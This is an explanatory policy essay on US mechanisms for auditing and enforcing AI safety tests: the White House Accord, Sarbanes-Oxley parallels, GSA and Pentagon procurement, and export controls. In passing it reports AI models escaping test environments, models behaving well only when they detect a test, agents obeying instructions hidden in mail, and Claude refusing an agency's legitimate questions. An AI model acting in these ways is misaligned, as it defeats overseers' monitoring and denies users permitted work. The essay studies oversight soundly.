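NIST's new evaluation programme, which keeps its test questions hidden, will begin with models that interpret images as well as text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. Hiding the questions prevents cheating, but the next model may still answer them all correctly.

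OpenAI has suggested a measure that does not depend on a list of questions. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company proposes shared standards with a series of capability thresholds, and considers perplexity, alongside other evaluations, the most promising basis for them. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each token that actually comes next in a passage of N tokens, its perplexity is

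exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ).

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower perplexity. Perplexity can keep improving after models have solved every question in an ordinary benchmark, and a developer can calculate it during training, before the model becomes a product.

But perplexity varies with the passage and with how a model divides text into tokens, so a standard would have to hold both constant or correct for them. It also misses abilities a developer adds later. Training a model to use tools or giving it more time to reason can make it much better at hacking, even if it predicts ordinary text no better. Evaluators might use perplexity to decide when to begin more specific tests, but it would be a weak basis for deciding whether a model may be released. OpenAI itself would judge progress past the first threshold by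 whether people can still monitor the model.

### The argument over industry influence

Under OpenAI's proposal, a company would help choose the measure that limits it, which is the kind of arrangement that worries critics of standard-setting. Companies can also pay an engineer to attend meetings for three years, which few charities or universities can afford. Civil rights groups do take part in NIST's consultations, as the National Fair Housing Alliance did with its *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), but a letter gives them much less influence than a seat on the committee that writes the next draft.

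Companies have blatantly influenced a private standard to keep out a competing product. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered allowing plastic pipe for electrical wires in its National Electrical Code, a private text that many state and local governments adopt as law. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change at its annual meeting. They won, 394 to 390. The Supreme Court held in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) that Allied, the leading steel pipe maker, was not immune from antitrust liability for recruiting the voters, but by then the plastic pipe maker that sued had spent years in court.

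Influence over AI guidance is usually less crude and harder to judge. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta founded with other companies and universities, says NIST adopted many of its recommendations in the second draft of AI 800-1. NIST may have given in to a powerful lobby, or the group may have pointed out real mistakes. Scale AI, which sells data and testing services to AI developers, has published a benchmark of chemistry risks through a partnership with CAISI. The benchmark should help government agencies judge the risk of models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta bought 49% of Scale in 2025, so a frontier model developer has a large stake in a company that helps the government evaluate such models.

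Defenders of industry's role reply that nobody else knows enough. The developers have the models, the computing power and most of the people who have run these tests at scale. A committee without them might write a test that is impossible to carry out or that any competent engineer could defeat. This is a strong argument for having companies help design the tests, but a much weaker one for letting them choose the limit, because deciding how much danger the public should accept does not require knowing how to train a model. The Defense Department, for example, did not need its contractors' agreement to set the pass mark at 88.

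Company experts can also catch a government's mistakes. In 2006 NIST approved a method, promoted by the NSA, for generating the random numbers that encryption software uses to make secret keys. NIST had published the method in full, which allowed two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, to find a flaw. In 2007 they showed that whoever had chosen certain constants in the method might be able to predict its output and so read the encrypted messages. Documents leaked in 2013 strengthened the suspicion that the NSA had planted the weakness, and NIST withdrew the method in 2014.

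## The White House Accord and its outside auditors

On 29 September 2026 six companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord, a one-page voluntary agreement in which the companies promised to hire outside auditors to check their safety controls. No NIST document or technical standard set a pass mark for those checks. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

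### What the companies promised

The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces most of the accord's text, which describes four "layers of controls and audits". Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended), especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and to stop them from hacking into other systems. An internal team is to check that these controls work, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" is to make its own assessment. An independent committee of the board of directors is to receive reports from all of them and make sure the company fixes any problems.

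Suppose a developer blocks the agents it is training from using the internet and has software that raises an alarm if one gets through. The internal team would try to get an agent past the barrier. The outside auditor might repeat the attempt or examine the team's records, and the directors would ask management what it had done about any escape. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models escaped their test environments.

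The Accord creates no legal duty, sets no penalty and puts no agency in charge of compliance, though Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories accept only that "over time" it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

The Accord itself had no timetable. On 3 December, federal officials met the companies and announced some dates, which CNA (2026) reported, citing a White House statement.

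| Deadline | What the companies are to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls, and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

The auditor's contract comes a month before the minimum standards are due, so the two sides will have to agree on what to examine before that deadline. The statement, as reported, doesn't make clear whether all six companies will have the same minimum, and it gives no date for a first audit report.

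### The Super Intelligence Force

The officials at the December meeting belonged to the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October with Jay Clayton as chair. Its three vice chairs are FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, defence undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are also members, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

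The Force has 120 days to write a report for Trump on AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible effects of excessive regulation. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the period began when the group adopted its charter on 15 October, which puts the deadline at 12 February 2027. The charter reportedly also includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards.

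*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that at its first official meeting, the Force commissioned the President's science advisers to do a separate study of AI risk but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system for companies to give early warning of hacks and other incidents. Clayton and national cyber director Sean Cairncross took charge of a working group on the Accord.

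That same week the Force's leaders told AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The Force only coordinates policy, so an agency such as Ferguson's would have to impose any punishment. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy backed by Congress.

### How the audit works

#### Choosing and paying the auditor

Each developer chooses its own auditor, and the Accord does not bar it from paying for the work. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic, although it said when it announced the deal that pooled or government money would be better (Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). An auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason to avoid upsetting that client. Someone else could provide the money, but the Accord sets up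 no fund for this.

The Accord also does not define independence. A firm could help design a developer's controls and then judge whether they work. Desai (2026) uses this conflict as an example in *Schellman CEO*. Her firm sells AI audits, so she would gain from rules that favour accredited assessors like hers. Her argument is still sound, because two developers could both keep the promise with audits of very different quality, and outsiders could not tell them apart.

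#### Access to the company

The auditor can see only what the developer agrees to show it. The most generous arrangement announced so far is Anthropic's with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites the Accord and an earlier promise by the company. Six METR employees have received company computers, office space and access to internal tools much like that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They are not allowed to see customers' data, legally privileged material or some details of how the models are built. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic worries those design details could leak, because evaluators may also work for its competitors.

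METR may publish its findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can redact passages in a few categories agreed in advance, but METR may then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The Accord does not distinguish between the two arrangements.

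Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change, and the bank cannot send the examiner away.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire, and presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and finds OpenAI's claim plausible, but argues that the agreements fall short of a promise that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made in September to give evaluators the same access as employees. If Mowshowitz is right, a company can satisfy the Accord while giving its assessors much less access than METR has at Anthropic. The White House statement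 of 3 December reportedly named no auditors for the other four signatories.

#### The standard and the report

The auditor is to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which in practice means as the developer intends. An alarm meant only to record an agent's escapes would pass if it recorded every one, even though the agent still escaped. An auditor could apply an outside standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, but the Accord doesn't require one. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to write standards and best practices. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that these meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued AI developers for allegedly coordinating to slow development.

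The report goes to the board committee. The company does not have to publish it or send it to the government, so the public may have only the company's word that it passed the audit. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* adds that the text leaves open what the committee must do about a serious problem. If the auditor found that a model could escape its test environment, the directors should make sure the company fixes this, but they could let the company release the model first. The auditor could protest or resign. The FTC might act against a developer that lied to the public about the result, but it would be harder to pursue one that kept quiet.

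### Comparison with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

American companies already have to let outsiders check the internal controls on their accounts, though not those on their AI models. Congress tightened the rules in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had hidden large debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen earned $25 million from auditing Enron and another $27 million from other work for it.

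#### The statute

Federal law has required public companies to have their accounts audited since the 1930s. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, set its fee and oversee its work. The auditor may not also keep the client's books or design its accounting systems, and the partner in charge must give up the client after five years. Executives must certify the accounts and may not mislead the auditor. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

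Most larger public companies must obtain a separate audit opinion on their internal controls. This part of the Act most resembles the Accord, because the auditor examines both the figures and the procedures that should catch errors and fraud.

#### The auditing standard

To form that opinion, the auditor follows a published standard that defines a "material weakness" as a flaw, or combination of flaws, that creates a reasonable possibility that the company will fail to prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts in time. If the auditor finds even one, it must report that the company's controls are not effective. The opinion appears in the annual report, where investors can read it.

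Financial auditors share a definition of a serious weakness in a company's controls, even if they disagree about how likely or how large an error must be to meet it. AI auditors have no agreed definition for a model's controls, and writing one would be harder than in accounting, partly because a model may behave well only when it detects a test. The American Institute of CPAs, the accountants' professional body, has joined with the company AIUC to offer an examination of a firm's controls together with quarterly technical tests of its AI agents. Desai considers this a promising step, but the accord's signatories do not have to use it, and certifying an agent does not determine whether its developer should release the next model.

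#### The oversight board

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit body under the SEC's supervision. Firms that audit public companies must register with it. The board writes auditing standards, inspects the largest firms every year, and can fine auditors or ban them from this work. It is funded mainly by compulsory fees on public companies, which cannot withhold the fees if they dislike an inspection.

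Before 2002 the accounting profession largely supervised itself, and the big firms reviewed one another. Weeks after Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave a clean report on the quality controls of Andersen, Enron's auditor. The law already required Enron to be audited, and Andersen had professional standards to follow, but nobody independent of the profession regularly inspected Andersen's work. The White House Accord has no statute requiring an audit, no auditing standard and no oversight board.

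| Question | White House Accord | Audit under Sarbanes-Oxley |
|---|---|---|
| Who hires and pays the auditor? | The developer chooses; the text does not say who pays | The company, through independent directors |
| Who may do the audit? | Anyone the developer considers independent | Firms registered with the oversight board |
| What may the auditor see? | Whatever the developer agrees to | What it needs to reach an opinion |
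| What does it measure against? | The developer's own intentions | Published accounting and control criteria |
| Who receives the result? | The board committee | The board committee, the SEC and investors |
| What follows from a bad result? | Directors should see that the company fixes it | Public disclosure; sometimes SEC action |
| Who inspects the auditor? | Nobody | The oversight board |

Public companies also pay their own auditors, so payment by the developer does not make an AI audit worthless. In accounting, the law limits the harm by restricting what else auditors can sell to their clients and by having an oversight board inspect their work. The board's inspectors still found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they examined in 2023, though they deliberately chose many risky ones. In 2019 KPMG paid a $50 million penalty after some of its staff used stolen lists of the audits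 that inspectors planned to examine, much as a developer might train a model on leaked test questions.

The public-company system also relies on investors, who have their own money at risk and may sell their shares or demand new management after a bad report. A customer who wants a chatbot to write software has much less reason to leave after learning that the same model could help someone attack a hospital. Publishing AI audits would inform outsiders, but it would probably put less pressure on a developer than a bad accounting report does, so the lack of a sanction matters more.

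### Speed, flexibility and consent

The best argument for the Accord is that a voluntary arrangement can start work before a regulator has finished the first draft of a rule. Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley in July 2002, but auditors did not start giving the required opinions on internal controls until late 2004. METR's team was inside Anthropic 16 days after the companies signed the Accord. The Accord does not deserve all the credit for that speed, since Amodei had promised embedded evaluators on 12 September.

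It is also easier to adapt. National Law Review suggests that a duty to have effective controls and independent tests may last longer than detailed rules on how to build a model. This argument is persuasive for the tests, which soon go out of date. It does not explain why the Accord leaves out rules on conflicts of interest, since a ban on auditing one's own work would not need rewriting for each new model.

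Finally, all six companies, which include most of the leading American developers, agreed to the accord, so they are unlikely to challenge it in court. Trump opposes new regulation, and the practical alternative in September may have been no federal commitment. But each company's consent lasts only as long as the company finds it convenient. President Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments from AI companies in 2023, including outside security testing, and Congress had not made them binding three years later.

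Officials and outside experts have suggested ways to strengthen the Accord. On 12 October, Kupor raised the possibility that auditors could report to boards while the government verified and enforced compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. That would probably need an act of Congress, and lawmakers have already drafted proposals for compulsory audits. Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations proposes an industry body that would set safety and security standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). Such a body could start sooner, but if the developers also controlled its funding and inspections, it would resemble the self-supervision that failed to catch Andersen.

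Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, knows the accounting system well. Under him, the agency replaced the oversight board's entire membership. According to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, he has cited the risk models that the SEC and the Federal Reserve developed with the financial industry as an example for AI. Both agencies could consult banks and brokers without depending on their consent, because Congress had already given them the power to write rules and punish violations.

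## Government purchasing as a means of enforcement

As a customer, the federal government can demand tests of an AI model without a new regulatory law. Agencies buy chatbots, coding tools and agents for their own staff, and a company that wants the business has to accept their terms. The Defense Department made NIST's SP 800-171 binding on its contractors in this way. The terms for frontier models are newer and looser. Test results seem to have played no part in the harshest use of purchasing power so far, the Defense Department's exclusion of Anthropic in March 2026.

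### How a failed test could cost a company a sale

Suppose an agency wants an AI agent to sort its incoming mail. An attacker could hide instructions in a letter, so the agency's request for bids allows the AI to follow such instructions in at most 2% of 500 unpublished trials. A vendor submits its own test results with its bid. The agency then runs the trials itself and rejects the bid because the AI follows the hidden instructions in 18 of them (3.6%).

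The agency has to announce this requirement in advance, because federal purchasing law requires it to judge bids by the criteria it published. A losing bidder can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, or sue in the Court of Federal Claims. If the agency applied a secret threshold or ran the trials badly, it might have to rerun the competition.

One test before signing is not enough, since the vendor may replace the underlying model a few months later. A well-written contract would require the vendor to announce the change, and would let the agency repeat the test and suspend the agent if it failed. If the vendor did not fix the fault, the agency could terminate the contract for cause and might recover the extra cost of a replacement. The government can usually also end a contract for convenience, but it has to pay for the work already done.

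### What the White House requires of agencies

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules in memoranda that bind agencies and apply to vendors only through contracts. It issued two memoranda on AI in April 2025 and a third that December.

| Memorandum | Subject | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| M-25-21, April 2025 | Agencies' use of AI | Testing and monitoring of "high-impact" systems |
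| M-25-22, April 2025 | Buying AI | Contract terms on data, performance and dependence on one vendor |
| M-26-04, December 2025 | Buying language models | Contract terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality |

M-25-21 comes closest to attaching a consequence to a test. It requires agencies to test high-impact AI systems before deployment, assess their likely effects and keep them under human oversight. A system is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, such as whether someone receives a benefit. OMB gave agencies a year to comply and told them to stop using any high-impact system that did not meet these requirements, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant a waiver. But each agency designs its own tests, and a failure only stops that agency from using the system for that particular purpose.

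The General Services Administration (GSA) based the contract clause it proposed in March 2026 on M-25-22, according to *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). OMB wrote M-26-04 to carry out President Trump's July 2025 order against "woke AI". None of the three memoranda limits how good a model may be at hacking or helping someone make a weapon, and the first two exempt national security systems.

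### GSA's contract clause

GSA runs catalogues that other agencies can order from. On 28 September 2026 it issued a clause for contracts in which the government buys a large language model, or a product with one as a "material feature", and government data goes into or comes out of the model. The clause applies to new GSA solicitations from 19 October. GSA planned to add it to its main catalogue contracts on 6 November, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", which let it change its contract terms before a formal rulemaking that is still to come.

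*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model, including for safety, and suspend its use at any time. This is the closest thing in civilian purchasing to an enforceable evaluation of a frontier model. A contractor must also report a material violation or a security incident within 72 hours, give officials a way to oversee the model and intervene, and disclose if it knows that a foreign government had the model modified. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes these duties in detail.

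The lawyers' summaries of the clause mention no compulsory test and no pass mark. An official in one agency could suspend a model after a bad result while another agency kept using it. Agencies are also poor at sharing what they learn. GAO recommended that GSA and three large departments systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases so that other agencies could use them, and all four agreed.

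GSA's clause uses one NIST document, the AI Risk Management Framework. The clause defines which subcontractors must accept its terms partly by a list of AI tasks in an appendix to the framework, as The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains. That list now has contractual force as part of a definition, but the framework's advice on managing risk remains voluntary.

GSA softened the clause as companies commented on it. In March it proposed to ban AI components from foreign companies and to take a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". It dropped both in June, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version also replaced "unbiased AI principles" with a duty to make reasonable efforts towards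 accuracy and objectivity. Vendors evidently have some bargaining power, at least when they object together. GSA still insisted that the clause override any conflicting terms of service.

### CAISI's agreement with GSA

On 18 March 2026 CAISI and GSA signed a memorandum of understanding on testing for USAi, a GSA platform where federal employees can try chatbots, coding assistants and summarising tools from different companies. In the platform's announcement, GSA official Josh Gruenbaum described it as a place to explore models "prior to making procurement decisions". CAISI's help therefore comes mainly before an agency signs a contract or puts a model into daily use.

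CAISI will select benchmarks, interpret the results and test models by hand in ordinary federal work, according to MeriTalk's *GSA, NIST Launch AI Evaluation Standards Partnership*. CAISI and GSA will also write guidelines for assessing models before deployment and provide tools for measuring their performance afterwards, according to NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026).

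NIST's announcement gives CAISI no power to exclude a product and does not oblige GSA to act on a poor result. GSA could stop offering a model that did badly, and an agency could write one of CAISI's tests into its next request for bids. Purchasing officials would make either decision, and they could also buy the product despite the result.

GSA's tests may have little to do with frontier risk. Its stated goal is to help agencies adopt AI faster and more securely, so it needs to know whether a model summarises a file correctly and protects the data in it. A model could pass both tests, and might well be the best coding assistant on the platform, while being dangerously good at writing malware.

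### FedRAMP, where an assessment leads to a decision

The government already has a purchasing system in which an outside assessment leads to an official decision. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which Congress put into statute in 2022, approves cloud services. In the traditional process, a cloud company implements security controls from NIST's catalogue. An accredited assessor, usually paid by the company, examines the service, tries to break into it and reports the weaknesses that remain. A federal official then decides whether the government can accept the risk and, if so, signs an authorisation. Other agencies can reuse the assessor's evidence, and the company must keep supplying new evidence. The government can withdraw the authorisation if security worsens.

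A company without FedRAMP authorisation can lose government sales. GSA's new clause, for instance, generally requires government data to stay on agreed premises or in FedRAMP-authorised services. But FedRAMP assessors examine security measures such as passwords, encryption and logs, so a cloud service could pass even if it runs a model that would help someone make a pathogen.

FedRAMP's procedure could be useful for frontier models even though its controls are not. A FedRAMP assessor reports to an official who must either accept the risk in writing or refuse it, whereas an auditor under the White House Accord reports to the developer's own directors, who may do nothing. Adapting the procedure to models would first require a pass mark, which NIST's documents lack.

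### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

A federal agency can also exclude a supplier altogether as a "supply chain risk". Congress passed the laws behind this label mainly to prevent sabotage and spying, for instance by a company controlled by a foreign government. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, applied the label to an American frontier developer.

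#### The dispute

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department in July 2025. The contract barred the use of Anthropic's Claude models for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to accept that language, and Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

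In a social media post on 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could conduct "any commercial activity" with the company. Neither man cited a legal authority, as *Anthropic Designated a "Supply Chain Risk"* (Mortlock, Mosman and Levine, 2026) pointed out at the time.

Anthropic received two letters from the department on 4 March, each designating the company under a different statute. Two days later, the department's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. The company did not receive the formal determination behind one of the letters until 19 March, according to the brief that Anthropic (2026) filed in court.

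#### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic had to challenge the designations separately, and it won one case and lost the other.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm? | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |
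| Position in early December 2026 | Permanently blocked | In force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the department had misused its statute and violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public statements. She called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

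The D.C. Circuit case concerned section 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the court had declined to suspend the designation, though it thought Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). In September the majority asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and held that a supplier can be a risk without intending harm. It also excused the department for skipping the advance notice the statute requires, reasoning that the omission had made no difference (Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026)). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she read the statute as requiring malicious intent.

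On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that the full court will probably agree to hear the case, because the D.C. Circuit has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by 4 December.

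#### Whether an evaluation played any part

The government gave the D.C. Circuit two main pieces of evidence that Claude might fail the military. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, a problem Anthropic later resolved, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would breach its terms of use. The department feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after delivery, and the court relied instead on Anthropic's control over training and possible updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

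The refusals came up during use. None of this was a structured evaluation, and neither law firm mentions one by CAISI, the NSA or anyone else. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, gave a simpler reason on CNBC on 20 November, saying the company was a risk because its terms of service ruled out uses that the department needed. Freedom Bunker's *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks.

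A test could have helped settle the factual part of the dispute. The department could have given Claude a thousand realistic military requests, counted how many legitimate ones it refused, and run the same requests on competing models. Refusing one request in a thousand would be a much weaker reason for exclusion than refusing one in ten. The department did not need to run such a test because the court took a deferential approach. The test also would not have resolved the argument over autonomous weapons, where Anthropic was refusing on principle.

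The majority's reading of section 4713 could make evaluations matter more in later cases. The statute covers the risk that any person might extract data from a system or manipulate it. An agent that obeys instructions hidden in a stranger's email fits that description better than Anthropic's terms of use do. CAISI already measures how often agents follow such instructions. If no one has to prove bad intent, a poor score on a hijacking test might be enough to justify an exclusion.

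### The orders against DeepSeek

The government had this kind of test result for DeepSeek when it excluded the company's products. The Department of Homeland Security signed the exclusion order on 24 July 2026 and published it on 20 October. The order requires civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and other companies' tools built on its models, and bars them from buying DeepSeek's products.

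The order came through the Federal Acquisition Security Council, a group of agencies that takes referrals about risky suppliers from inside and outside the government. According to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), the council makes a recommendation, and then Homeland Security, the Defense Department or the Director of National Intelligence can issue an order for the agencies under its authority. By statute, the council's members include the Commerce Department and NIST, so CAISI has an obvious way to bring a bad result to officials who can act on it.

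It is unclear whether CAISI's evaluations influenced the orders against DeepSeek. CAISI had published two evaluations of DeepSeek's models before July, and the first had found that agents built on one of the models were easy to hijack. The reasons listed in IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026) are mostly about data. DeepSeek has servers in China, where the law gives the state broad access to them, and what federal employees type could become useful intelligence. Homeland Security also warned of malware and other weaknesses, but cited outside research on DeepSeek's iPhone app. The Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence issued their own orders without giving reasons, according to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026). The council may have considered CAISI's findings in private, but the published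 reasons do not depend on them.

Beyond barring purchases, the orders now require many civilian contractors to make a reasonable inquiry into whether they supplied DeepSeek's technology or used it on a contract, including through subcontractors. Contractors that find any must report it within three business days, according to The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026). Agencies can apply to CISA for an exception.

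### How much pressure purchasing can apply

Figures for the federal share of frontier developers' revenue are hard to find, but direct sales to the government seem to matter little to the largest developers. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1, which suggests that they wanted the relationship more than the money. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November 2026. The company's Pentagon contract was worth about a quarter of one per cent of that sum, which investors put up while the designation was in force.

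Anthropic nonetheless says that its exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, an estimate no court has confirmed. If it is roughly right, most of the damage must have come from other customers, such as defence contractors that dropped Claude to be safe. The surviving designation covers only work for the Defense Department, and contractors have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a contracting officer tells them to in writing. But a company that builds aircraft for both the Air Force and commercial airlines may find it simpler to use one AI model throughout. The threat of losing such customers probably influences a large developer more than the threat of losing a federal contract.

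Purchasing terms do not bind a developer that sells nothing to the government, directly or through contractors. *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that private businesses and individuals may still use DeepSeek. Purchasing terms also do little about a model that is not for sale, because a company can train a dangerous model and run thousands of copies in its own laboratory without offering it to an agency.

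#### Purchasing for other purposes

A buyer cares first about whether a product does what it needs. Michael argued that the department's suppliers include weapons developers, so an AI model they may not use for weapons is not useful to the department. This is a reasonable argument for ending a contract, but a less convincing one for calling the company a security risk, particularly since the department kept using Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report that Freedom Bunker cites. The difficulty of replacing software during a war may explain the delay, but officials apparently judged the model safe enough to rely on in the meantime.

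The case also gives other developers a reason to be wary of building in restrictions. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government could use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A developer might reasonably conclude that a model that refuses too much is a greater commercial risk than one that refuses too little. Purchasing officials could instead require strong safeguards, and they probably would for an agent that sorts a civilian agency's mail. But if a military customer wants fewer refusals, officials can use the same contract powers to weaken the protections that a safety test is supposed to check.

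## Export controls and emergency economic powers

In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off foreign access to Claude Fable 5. Export controls are one of four economic powers that can affect an AI developer whether or not it sells to the government. All four come from statutes that Congress passed with war or foreign threats in mind. None of them requires officials to test a model before they act, or to act on a bad test result.

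| Power | What has to happen first | What officials can order |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Officials decide that an export could harm national security or foreign policy | A licence before the item goes abroad or to a foreigner |
| Defense Production Act of 1950 | The President considers the step necessary for national defence | Priority for government contracts; answers to surveys |
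| Foreign-adversary technology rules, from 2019 | The Commerce Department finds an undue risk in technology from a listed country | A ban or conditions on buying and using it |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 | The President declares an emergency over a largely foreign threat | A freeze or ban on dealings that involve a foreign interest |

### Export controls

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps a list of more than 3,000 items, including software and technical information, that companies need a licence to send to some or all foreign countries. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey by the legal think tank LawAI, says BIS can also restrict unlisted items based on their recipient or intended use. For example, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 23 November 2026 BIS blacklisted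 Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping to supply restricted chips to China. A person who wilfully breaks the export rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

An export can take place entirely within the United States. If a developer in San Francisco gives controlled technology to an engineer who is an Indian citizen on a work visa, the regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to India. A control on a model's weights could therefore stop a company's foreign staff from working on them.

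BIS usually has to write a regulation to add an item to its list. It can act faster by sending one company an "is informed" letter, which requires the company, from the moment the letter arrives, to have a licence to export a particular item to a particular destination. BIS does not have to publish the letter or invite comments, and it can later license sales to some customers, refuse others or withdraw the requirement. Before June 2026 it had sent such letters to Nvidia about chip sales to China, as HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) recounts.

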